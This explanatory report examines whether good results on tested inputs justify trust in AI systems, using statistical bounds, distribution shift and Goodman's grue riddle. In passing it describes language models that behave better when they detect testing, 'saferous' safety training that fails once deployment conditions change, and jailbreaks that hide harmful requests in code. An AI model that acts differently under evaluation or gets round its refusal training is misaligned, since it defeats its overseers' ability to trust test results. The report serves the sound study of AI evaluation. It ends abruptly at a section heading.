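# Does good behaviour on tested inputs justify trust in an AI system?

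## The step from passing tests to deserving trust

Developers test AI systems on some inputs and then use them on others. They treat a good score on the first set as a reason to expect good behaviour on the second. Philosophers and statisticians have long studied this kind of inference, from observed cases to unobserved ones. It is harder with AI systems because nobody wrote the rule that the system follows, and because the conditions of use often differ from those of the test.

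*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a study of reliability in machine learning, uses the running example of a program that labels chest X-rays "COVID-19" or "no COVID-19". Suppose a company collects 50,000 correctly labelled X-rays from three hospitals and builds such a program from them, holding some back for testing. The program labels 95% of the held-back X-rays correctly. The company then offers it to a fourth hospital, which supplied none of the images. Should that hospital expect the same accuracy on its own X-rays?

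Medical studies often don't test whether a model's good results carry over to new data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* covers 213 studies, of which only 40 tested their model on an independent dataset. Most of those 40 used another public collection of images rather than patients at separate institutions.

### Training, testing and distributions

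The classifier is a learned model. Its designers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, typically a neural network, and a training algorithm changes those numbers until the outputs match the labels on the training images. The designers never write down what COVID-19 looks like on an X-ray, and the resulting function *f* from images to labels may be very hard to interpret.

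A close match on the training images is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a deep neural network trained on white noise will fit its training sample closely and then fail on new samples. Developers therefore split their data into three parts before they begin. They use the training data to set the model's numbers, the validation data to choose between versions of the model, and the test data only at the end. A test on this last part is called a held-out test. In the example, the split might be 40,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and 5,000 test images, with the model labelling 4,750 of the test images correctly.

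What does that score estimate? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish two quantities. Let the loss ℓ be 0 when a label is right and 1 when it is wrong. The empirical error is the average loss over the *n* test items, each an image *xᵢ* with its correct label *yᵢ*:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The test error here is 0.05, and anyone with the test data can compute it. The expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the average loss over an endless supply of further cases from the same source, so nobody can observe it.

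"The same source" means the same distribution. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible combination of image and label. For the three hospitals, it reflects which patients come in, how many are ill, which machines take the pictures and how the staff position the patients. Nobody could write this distribution down, but the theory assumes that it exists and that the test images are independent random draws from it.

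A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions the test data came from and the conditions of use. For the X-ray case, Freiesleben and Grote mention different room lighting, new cameras and a change in the patient population. The fourth hospital may well differ in all of these ways, but a shift can also happen within a single hospital. Dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but less common with the variants of 2022. This shift would have affected a model that diagnosed from symptoms, even in its original clinic. Using a model can also cause a shift. If a hospital used one to guide triage, patients who distrust algorithms might go elsewhere.

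### What "tested range" can mean

Calling the classifier safe to use "within its tested range" can mean at least three things. The same X-ray can be inside that range under one meaning and outside it under another.

"Tested inputs" can mean the items tried, in this case 5,000 particular images. A claim about the system's performance on those images is as certain as the scoring, but it is no use to a new patient, whose image isn't among them.

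It can also mean the distribution that the items came from. Statistical estimates of average error on new cases depend on this meaning. But it gives the staff no way to tell whether the image in front of them came from that distribution, and an average can hide a group on which the classifier fails. If 50 of the 5,000 test images show children and the classifier gets all of them wrong, that lowers its accuracy by only one percentage point.

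Or it can mean a described set of conditions, such as adults X-rayed standing and from the front, on either of two named scanner models. A technician can check whether an image fits this description. But the description may leave out something that matters, or there may be very few test images for some of the conditions it covers.

A case can fit either of the last two meanings without fitting the other. A child's X-ray from one of the original hospitals belongs to the distribution but falls outside the description. An adult's X-ray from the fourth hospital, taken on one of the named scanners, fits the description but comes from a different source. To avoid this sort of confusion, Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks evaluators to record five things about every test: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome scored and the period.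 He treats the population as a rule for generating or admitting cases, "not just a list of cases".

Another way to define the tested range is geometric. A thermometer checked at 0, 50 and 100 degrees has a tested range of 0 to 100 degrees. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, so the tested range for a set of images is the convex hull of their points. For pins on a board, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses this definition: a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the hull of the old data and extrapolates when it lies outside.

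They then show that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of the old ones. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the old points in any one direction, and a high-dimensional space has an enormous number of directions. They use a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point will almost certainly lie inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d old points, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. At *d* = 100, that threshold is about eleven trillion points. A small greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 dimensions.

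Pixels may be the wrong space to measure in. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the measurement on the features that a trained network computes from an image. With only 30 of the 512 features, picked at random, 14% of test images of handwritten digits lay inside the hull, as did 0% and 1% of test images from two collections of photographs. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that a network's activity varies along far fewer dimensions than the network has units. He compressed the activity of 128 units into 8 or even 4 numbers with almost no loss of accuracy, and most test images did lie inside the hull in the compressed space. But he too concluded that the hull is the wrong measure, because closeness to training examples was a better guide to whether the network got an image right.

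So the geometric answer depends on the choice of space, and even then we can infer little about performance from it. Researchers usually call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source or different conditions than the training and test data, but by the hull criterion nearly every input would qualify, including new X-rays from the three original hospitals. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes the same problem in models of atoms and materials, where the hull criterion classifies most points in high dimensions as out-of-distribution.

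### Explaining and trusting

A regularity is a pattern in behaviour that someone can state as a general claim, such as "the classifier labels X-rays from these three hospitals correctly about 95% of the time". Whether this regularity is a reason to trust the classifier is a separate question from whether it explains anything, such as why a particular patient's image got the right label or what the classifier is doing.

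Doctors often have good reason to trust treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for decades, though why it works remains uncertain. Experience and trials gave them grounds to expect these effects, but knowing that aspirin relieves headaches would have taught a patient very little about why her headache had gone.

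Conversely, an excellent explanation of how a system works can be a reason not to trust it. Physicists understand pendulums very well, and the same theory explains why a pendulum clock keeps time in a hallway and loses it on a rolling ship. A navigator who knows the theory therefore has good reason not to rely on the clock at sea.

Whether we can explain a system and whether we can predict it are easily treated as one question, because explanation is a familiar route to prediction. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) describes the conventional view, on which people find out how a system works, use that to forecast its behaviour on new inputs, and base their trust on the forecast. The paper proposes skipping the explanation and training a second model to forecast the first one's behaviour, such as how likely it is to repeat its answer if run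 again. Good forecasts of this kind could support trust without explaining anything. But someone would have to test the forecaster, and we would then have to ask whether its test results justify trusting its forecasts.

Trust is different from reliance, which means acting as if a system will perform. The fourth hospital relies on the classifier from the day it starts sending patients home based on the classifier's labels, whatever its doctors think. Trust is warranted when there is good reason to expect the system to perform under the conditions in question.

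This notion of trust is thinner than the one most philosophers use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them regard trust as a kind of reliance with something added. An older version of the entry reports Annette Baier's view that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. We can ask whether a hospital has good grounds for expecting correct labels from an X-ray classifier without supposing that the classifier is capable of betrayal.

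*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) ties trust to a stated "contract" that the system is expected to keep in a given context, such as labelling correctly or treating patients of different races equally. It defines trust as warranted when the system's ability to keep the contract causes the trust. The paper's test is whether the trust would fall if the model were made worse. A doctor who trusts a model because of its polished interface would still trust a worse version, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good.

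A definition in terms of good reasons gives the same result for that doctor but a different one in cases of bad luck. If a hospital has a large, carefully drawn sample that happens to make a poor model look good, it has good reason to trust the model, even though the model has no competence to cause that trust. This definition seems better for deciding what a test justifies, because people outside the model have only evidence to go on.

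Jacovi and Miller also distinguish trust based on a system's reasoning from trust based on its record. A doctor may earn the first kind by citing good studies and the second by years of correct diagnoses. Trust based on a record, they argue, amounts to "trust in the evaluation scheme", since it is only as good as the match between the tested cases and future ones. Reliabilists, who hold that a reliable process can justify belief in its results, also rely on the record.

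### The steps of the inference

Getting from 4,750 correct labels to a hospital with good reason for trust takes several steps, and each needs support of its own.

Suppose a model scores 95% on 5,000 images from three hospitals. The first step is to infer that it will score roughly 95% on further images from the same hospitals. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this generalization and give three conditions that are together sufficient for it: the test data are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Nobody can test the second condition directly, so confidence in it has to come from knowing how the data were collected.

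Inferring from the source to new conditions, such as those at the fourth hospital, needs further support. Grote and colleagues stress that statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind the first step, gives no guarantee when the data come from a different distribution. The support has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from trials at other hospitals or from knowing what differs at the new one and why it shouldn't matter.

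People also easily infer the cause of a system's behaviour from the behaviour itself, moving from "it labels the images correctly" to "it detects signs of disease in the lungs". Test scores alone can't establish this, because many rules give the same labels on every tested image but different labels on new ones. The classifier might be responding to some mark of the hospital instead of anything in the lungs. Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue" to make the same point about induction in general. Explaining the system's behaviour depends heavily on this inference. Trust can sometimes be justified without it, given enough direct evidence from the new conditions, but knowing the cause also helps predict how the system will behave there. For example, an engineer who knew which features the classifier used could say which changes of scanner would disrupt it.

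The remaining step is to infer behaviour in use from behaviour under test. In a test, someone compares labels with reference answers, whereas in use, images arrive live, often without being cleaned up first, and a radiologist accepts or overrules the label. Some systems, especially language models, may also behave differently when there are signs that someone is testing them, though this is hardly a problem for an X-ray classifier. Even with a perfect estimate of performance in use, the hospital would still have a decision to make. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat that as a further inference, with conditions about the usefulness of the decision rule, fairness between groups and wider harmful effects.

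Supporting every step separately is still not enough, according to Reynolds. He writes the principle as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

which means that good grounds for one inference and good grounds for another don't add up to good grounds for running the second on the output of the first. In his invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant texts come with the question. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos drafted by a legal search application. Now suppose the application overlooks a controlling precedent in a fifth of requests, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include a search for missing ones. Both figures stand, and a fifth of the finished memos are wrong. The first study never tested search and the second counted only fabricated citations. They had the word "legal" in common, which made them look like parts of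 one argument.

An evaluator can sometimes avoid the long chain of inference from the original score by gathering evidence directly in the setting of use, which Reynolds calls replacement. The fourth hospital could run the classifier on a sample of its own X-rays, with its own radiologists reading the output, and count the errors. That would give it grounds for trust in its own setting, but wouldn't show why the classifier works or how it would do in a fifth hospital. The hospital would also have to repeat the first step, inferring from its sample how the classifier would do on the X-rays of next winter's patients.

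## What a passed test shows about inputs like those tested

The classifier labelled 95% of 5,000 held-out X-rays correctly. If the same three hospitals keep supplying images from the same distribution, statisticians can work out how far from 95% its long-run accuracy could be. They can do this without knowing anything about how the classifier works, so this inference is the best-supported step in arguing from a test result to trust.

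### The margin of error

Take a fixed model and *n* test items drawn independently from one distribution. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the test error R̂(f) and the expected error R(f) differ by ε or more:

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 10,000 items, ε is 0.0136, so at least 95% of tests of that size give an error within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. For the classifier's 5,000 images, the margin is 1.9 points, which puts its expected error between roughly 3% and 7%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

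The formula doesn't depend on which rule the model follows. The margin would be the same whether the classifier was responding to lungs or to a hospital's mark on the film. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels either, so it makes no difference here that nearly every new X-ray lies outside the convex hull of the old ones. A hospital can therefore have good statistical grounds for trusting the classifier, within the distribution tested, without any explanation of how it reaches its answers.

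The 95% describes the procedure before anyone draws the sample. Grote and colleagues point out that the sample actually drawn may be unrepresentative, in which case it will mislead the tester, who may have no way of noticing.

Because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution and every error rate, its margin is wide. For an error rate near 5%, the usual normal approximation gives the classifier a margin of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 from Hoeffding's inequality. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes using Hoeffding's inequality to certify AI systems for regulators, acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough.

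### When the test finds no failures

Safety testers often see no failures at all, and then a much tighter bound is available. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 0.1%. (A one-sided Hoeffding bound on the same data gives only 2.2%.) To claim a rate below one in a million at the same confidence level, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

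An upper bound doesn't tell anyone how far to change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of risk by this ratio gives the new odds. Let the risky model produce harmful output at rate p₁ and the acceptable one at half that rate, p₀. For a clean run of *n* prompts the ratio is

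Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely cited test set, has 520 adversarial prompts. If the two failure rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, a run on AdvBench with no failures gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for the higher rate against the lower. Someone who began at even odds would still put the probability of the higher rate at 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts without a failure are enough to cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 9%.

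The evidence at 0.1% is weak partly because that rate is being compared with one half as large, and the two are hard to tell apart. But even in a comparison with a model that never fails, the ratio would be 0.59, because a model with a harm rate of 0.1% passes all 520 prompts about 59% of the time.

Kaur then runs the formula backwards. Suppose a tester wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less, can afford at most N prompts, and takes *r* as the ratio of the acceptable rate to the risky one. The lowest harm rate at which this is possible is roughly

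p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

With 100,000 prompts and both τ and *r* set at one half, p_min is 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. If harm is rarer than that, even a run with no failures can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe. The right τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, τ should be 0.01. Meeting that threshold takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

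What is feasible depends on the budget, here 100,000 prompts, and a budget ten times as large would move the boundary down tenfold. Kaur's other way past the boundary is a test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. For example, suppose a red-team campaign, a sustained attempt by experts to make a model misbehave, would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both kinds, its failure would be no evidence of safety. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts try, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

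Kaur also compares a clean sheet with a single harmful output among the *n* prompts, and finds that the clean sheet can be the stronger evidence. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at a harm rate of 0.13%, and above that the clean sheet shifts the odds more. At 0.27%, a single failure is no evidence either way. Above that, it favours the *safer* hypothesis, because the risky model should have failed more often (about five times at a rate of 1%). So a clean sheet outweighs a failure that points the other way only between 0.13% and 0.27%. A clean sheet also reveals little about whether the model can produce the output at all, a question that one reproduced failure nearly settles.

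### What the guarantee needs

These figures, like any held-out score, are valid under the assumptions that the test inputs were drawn independently, that they come from the same distribution as the inputs in actual use, and that nobody chose the model by looking at the test.

Test items often aren't independent because they come in families. Benchmark writers produce many prompts from a few templates, and a hospital may contribute several X-rays of one patient. The standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. If the 5,000 X-rays came in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 1,470 independent ones. What the testers count also matters. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four bad cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five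 responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what a user would care about.

If the test inputs come from a different source than users' inputs, a clean result alone puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because all the failures might be on inputs that users send constantly but the test almost never includes. How far scores carry over to new conditions is an empirical question, discussed later in this report.

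Even with identical inputs, an AI system may get a different number of tries in use than in testing. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Testers start it ten times at each milestone, and it fails all forty times. They want to claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts at a milestone. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only up to 10.

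The formulas also treat the failure rate as the same in testing and in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 1,000 clean tests reduce the odds that a coding assistant is misaligned from even to under 1 in 20,000. This calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant would misbehave on a fixed 1% of inputs, which would be false if it recognised tests and behaved better during them.

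### Reusing a test set

Developers rarely run a test only once. If they test *k* models fixed in advance, the margin of error grows slowly, in proportion to √(log k / n). With 10,000 items, it rises from 1.4 percentage points for one model to 2.3 for 1,000 models. If they instead use the scores to build the next model, that model depends on the test set, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly, even if nobody has seen a test item. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the guarantee then becomes exponentially worse in *k*.

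For example, an attacker can submit thousands of sets of random yes-or-no labels to the same test. By luck, some will score slightly above 50%. A majority vote among those sets combines their small advantages, so it can score well on the test while doing no better than a coin flip on fresh data.

Ordinary developers seem to do little damage by reusing a test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants repeatedly check their models against one held-out set and the organisers use another only once, for the final ranking. It compared the rankings on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and deliberately used test-set scores to choose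 hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that govern training. This inflated the scores on every task, but usually by less than the variation from other sources of randomness, such as how the data was split, and the ranking of models barely changed. A stable ranking is less useful to a hospital that needs a model's actual error rate than to a researcher choosing between models, though the errors in that rate were mostly small here too.

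One explanation for this good record is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, which reveals little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many scores, because far more submissions are then the best under some weighting of those scores. In the worst case, once the number of scores reaches the order of log k, the test set needed for k submissions grows with √k instead of log k. They tried a version of the majority-vote attack on four language-model benchmarks. When the attacker could see which submissions were unbeaten across the separate tasks, it ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when it saw only new records in the overall score. These were deliberate attacks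 with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in normal development.

### Averages and the groups inside them

Scoring a small group separately may still leave the error rate for that group uncertain. If the classifier had labelled all fifty of the children's X-rays correctly, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 6% for its error rate on children. A claim of "under 0.1%" for every group needs about 3,000 trials without an error in each group.

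Failures also tend to cluster in ways that nobody thought to check. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems to generate about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem about a juggler, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In two other cases, with different models, a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of failures. Someone whose work often involved the bad value would find the model far less reliable than its average. Average reliability also differed between models, by amounts a standard benchmark would hardly have shown. On one problem, two models had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

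The clustering makes it possible to measure rare failures with fewer samples. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million random samples. Kim and colleagues used importance sampling: they learned which inputs were prone to failure, sampled those more often and reweighted the results. In the best case, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same idea to outputs, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighting the results to match the original. But Kim and colleagues' method can only learn where failures are after finding some, and they left out the combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to find.

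### Reliability too high to test

Decades ago, aviation engineers faced the problem of inferring a failure rate from tests with no failures. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance over 30 years of at least one such failure from just one of the aircraft's many systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar level of reliability. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method practical. Extrapolating from the debugging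 record of one real program, they estimated that the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another *t* hours after t₀ hours without failure is

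t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of another million. An even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours without failure first. An observer who starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from the belief, which needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of that evidence, such as a good record with similar products and mathematical proofs about the design, and judged that even in combination they fell well short of what was needed.

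Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought the basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubts about the tests themselves became more important, such as whether the program that judged the answers was right. They also objected to readers who credited them with setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since that depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

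Testing time is less of an obstacle for a language model because a developer can run many copies at once, so testing three million prompts is feasible. But use has also grown, and at a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures daily.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to get more out of a small test by measuring near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that drew a refusal in testing may still have, say, a 0.1% chance of drawing dangerous instructions. They call this chance *p* the query's elicitation probability and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores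 the fraction S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they read off the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed.

In one experiment, researchers used a sample of 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 such queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes and models in that part of the study. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses were large. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

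The method assumes that test queries and later ones come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. They checked the method only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Applying it to billions of queries extrapolates further, though they expect the trend to hold.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two reasons the line may give a wrong forecast. The tail may not be straight that far out, or the test may contain no example of the kind of input that causes the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million gets round a model's refusals. A test of a million prompts will probably include none of these, while ten billion queries in use will include about a hundred, and a line fitted only to ordinary prompts won't account for them. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast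 on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals almost nothing about how it handles rare ones, a better forecasting method wouldn't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model itself so that its highest scores fall closer to the line. They tested this in two artificial settings. It cut the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in a game about keeping a password secret and about 14 in a grid with hidden traps.

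## Why the same test results fit many different rules

A held-out test doesn't reveal which rule a model follows, but that rule determines the model's outputs outside the test distribution. Suppose the X-ray classifier had labelled all 5,000 test images correctly. It might follow the rule "give the correct label", or it might equally follow the rule "give the correct label to images from these three hospitals, and answer 'no COVID-19' to all others". Both rules produce the same 5,000 labels, but the second would miss every COVID-19 case at the fourth hospital.

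### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman showed in the mid-twentieth century that every inference from observed cases faces this problem. Two hundred years earlier, David Hume had asked why we should expect observed patterns to continue at all, and found no answer that wasn't circular. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" remains even if we grant that some patterns continue. Roberts (2014) explains in *Again With the Grue!* that what we have observed always contains indefinitely many patterns, and they can't all continue. We need a justified way to choose which ones to project into the future.

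Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sets out the example with a thousand observed emeralds, all of them green. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before some future time T and it is green, or if nobody observes it before T and it is blue. The thousand emeralds are therefore all grue as well. If instances support a generalisation, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two claims conflict about any emerald that nobody observes before T, which would be green under the first and blue under the second. The second claim doesn't require any emerald to change colour, because the ones still in the ground at T would already be blue. Assuming that nature is uniform doesn't help, because a world of grue emeralds would also be uniform, in that all its emeralds would be grue.

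Goodman called a property projectible if observed cases support extending it to unobserved ones. Green seems projectible and grue doesn't, and this difference needs explaining.

"Grue" needs a time in its definition and "green" doesn't only because we start with "green" and "blue", so the time can't be what makes grue unfit for prediction. Goodman made this point by defining a second word, "bleen", for objects that are blue if someone observes them before T and green otherwise. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, "green" would be the word that needs a time. We would have to tell them that an object is green if someone observes it before T and it is grue, or if nobody observes it before T and it is bleen.

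"All emeralds are grue" is a gerrymandered generalisation, meaning that its boundaries fit the observed cases but there is no independent reason for drawing them there. The term comes from the way politicians draw electoral districts to suit themselves. A narrow claim needn't be gerrymandered. An engineer could defend limiting the claim "the classifier is accurate" to X-rays from two scanner models, since scanners differ in contrast and resolution. Limiting it to X-rays with file numbers up to 50,000 would be gerrymandered if the only reason for the limit was that the company's collection ended there.

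### Counting the rules that fit

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example small enough that the possible functions can be counted. It uses arithmetic modulo 19, which works like a clock with nineteen hours numbered 0 to 18, so 19 is the same as 0 and 20 is the same as 1. An unknown function f takes one of these numbers and returns one of them. The task is to work out f(0) after observing that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11.

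Most people would guess the first of these functions, but the second fits as well:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

At 4, 8 and 11, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and f₂ returns x. At 0, the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, which is 9 modulo 19 (−352 + 19 × 19 = 9). So at 0, f₁ returns 0 and f₂ returns 9.

These are only two of the possibilities. A function here is a table with nineteen entries. The observations fix three of them, and each of the other sixteen can take any of nineteen values, so 19¹⁶ functions fit, or about 288 quintillion. If the entry for 0 is also fixed, at 7 for example, fifteen entries remain free and 19¹⁵ functions fit, or about 15 quintillion. The count is the same for any other value at 0. In general, with *n* inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observations, k^(n−m) functions fit, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give any chosen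 value at any chosen unobserved input.

This is a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorem. A method that uses only the three observations makes the same guess about f(0) whichever of the 288 quintillion functions is the true one, so that guess is correct for one in nineteen of them. A method can beat chance only if it has an inductive bias that suits the true function. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

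Statistical learning theory recommends choosing from a small set of candidate rules, because a rule from a small set is unlikely to fit the data by luck. There are 19² = 361 rules of the form a₁x + a₀, including f₁. But there are also 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, including f₂, which multiplies out to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. The second set feels like cheating because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from f₂ after seeing the data, but the theory gives no reason to start with one set rather than the other. Preferring low powers of x isn't safe either, because rounding a number down to a multiple of ten is a simple rule that low-degree polynomials fit very badly.

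A bias, such as a preference for simple rules, can't be justified by its record alone. If simple rules were right on the first hundred problems, that record fits both "simple rules are always right" and "simple rules are right only on the first hundred problems". Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by treating the complete solution to each past problem as a single observation and again counting the possibilities that remain. However many problems a learner has seen, each solution to the next one is consistent with equally many of the remaining possibilities.

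Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, puts the problem in terms of probability. Suppose we are about to observe two emeralds, each green (G) or blue (B). We have to give each possible sequence a probability before looking. For this purpose an emerald is grue if it comes first and is green or comes second and is blue. Here are three ways of being even-handed:

| What gets equal probability | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance that the second is green, given a green first |
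|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each possible number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each possible number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Treating all possibilities alike doesn't settle what to predict, because we first have to decide what counts as a possibility. On one choice, we never learn anything: after seeing 99 of 100 emeralds, all green, we still give the last one a one-half chance of being green. On a second choice, we learn in the ordinary way, so each green emerald makes the next more likely to be green, while on a third it makes the next less likely to be green.

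All of this is consistent with the margins of error for a held-out test. If a model passes a large random test without a failure, any rival rule it follows probably differs from the intended one only on inputs that the test distribution rarely or never produces. If all the testing happened before T, the distribution never produces inputs from after T.

### "Saferous" behaviour

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI safety with an invented word, "saferous". It means safe while a condition E holds and dangerous otherwise, where E can be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding when people use the system. Every safe response in the training data was also saferous, so developers who think they are training a model to be safe could equally well be training it to be saferous.

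Emeralds have never turned out to be grue, but language models sometimes change their behaviour in a similar way. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and Ebtekar and colleagues observe that most jailbreaks amount to ending some condition E. Suppose that all the harmful requests in a model's safety training were in ordinary prose. The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in ordinary prose" would fit that training equally well. An attacker who puts a harmful request into a code ends that condition and finds out which rule the model learned.

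### What might favour one rule over another

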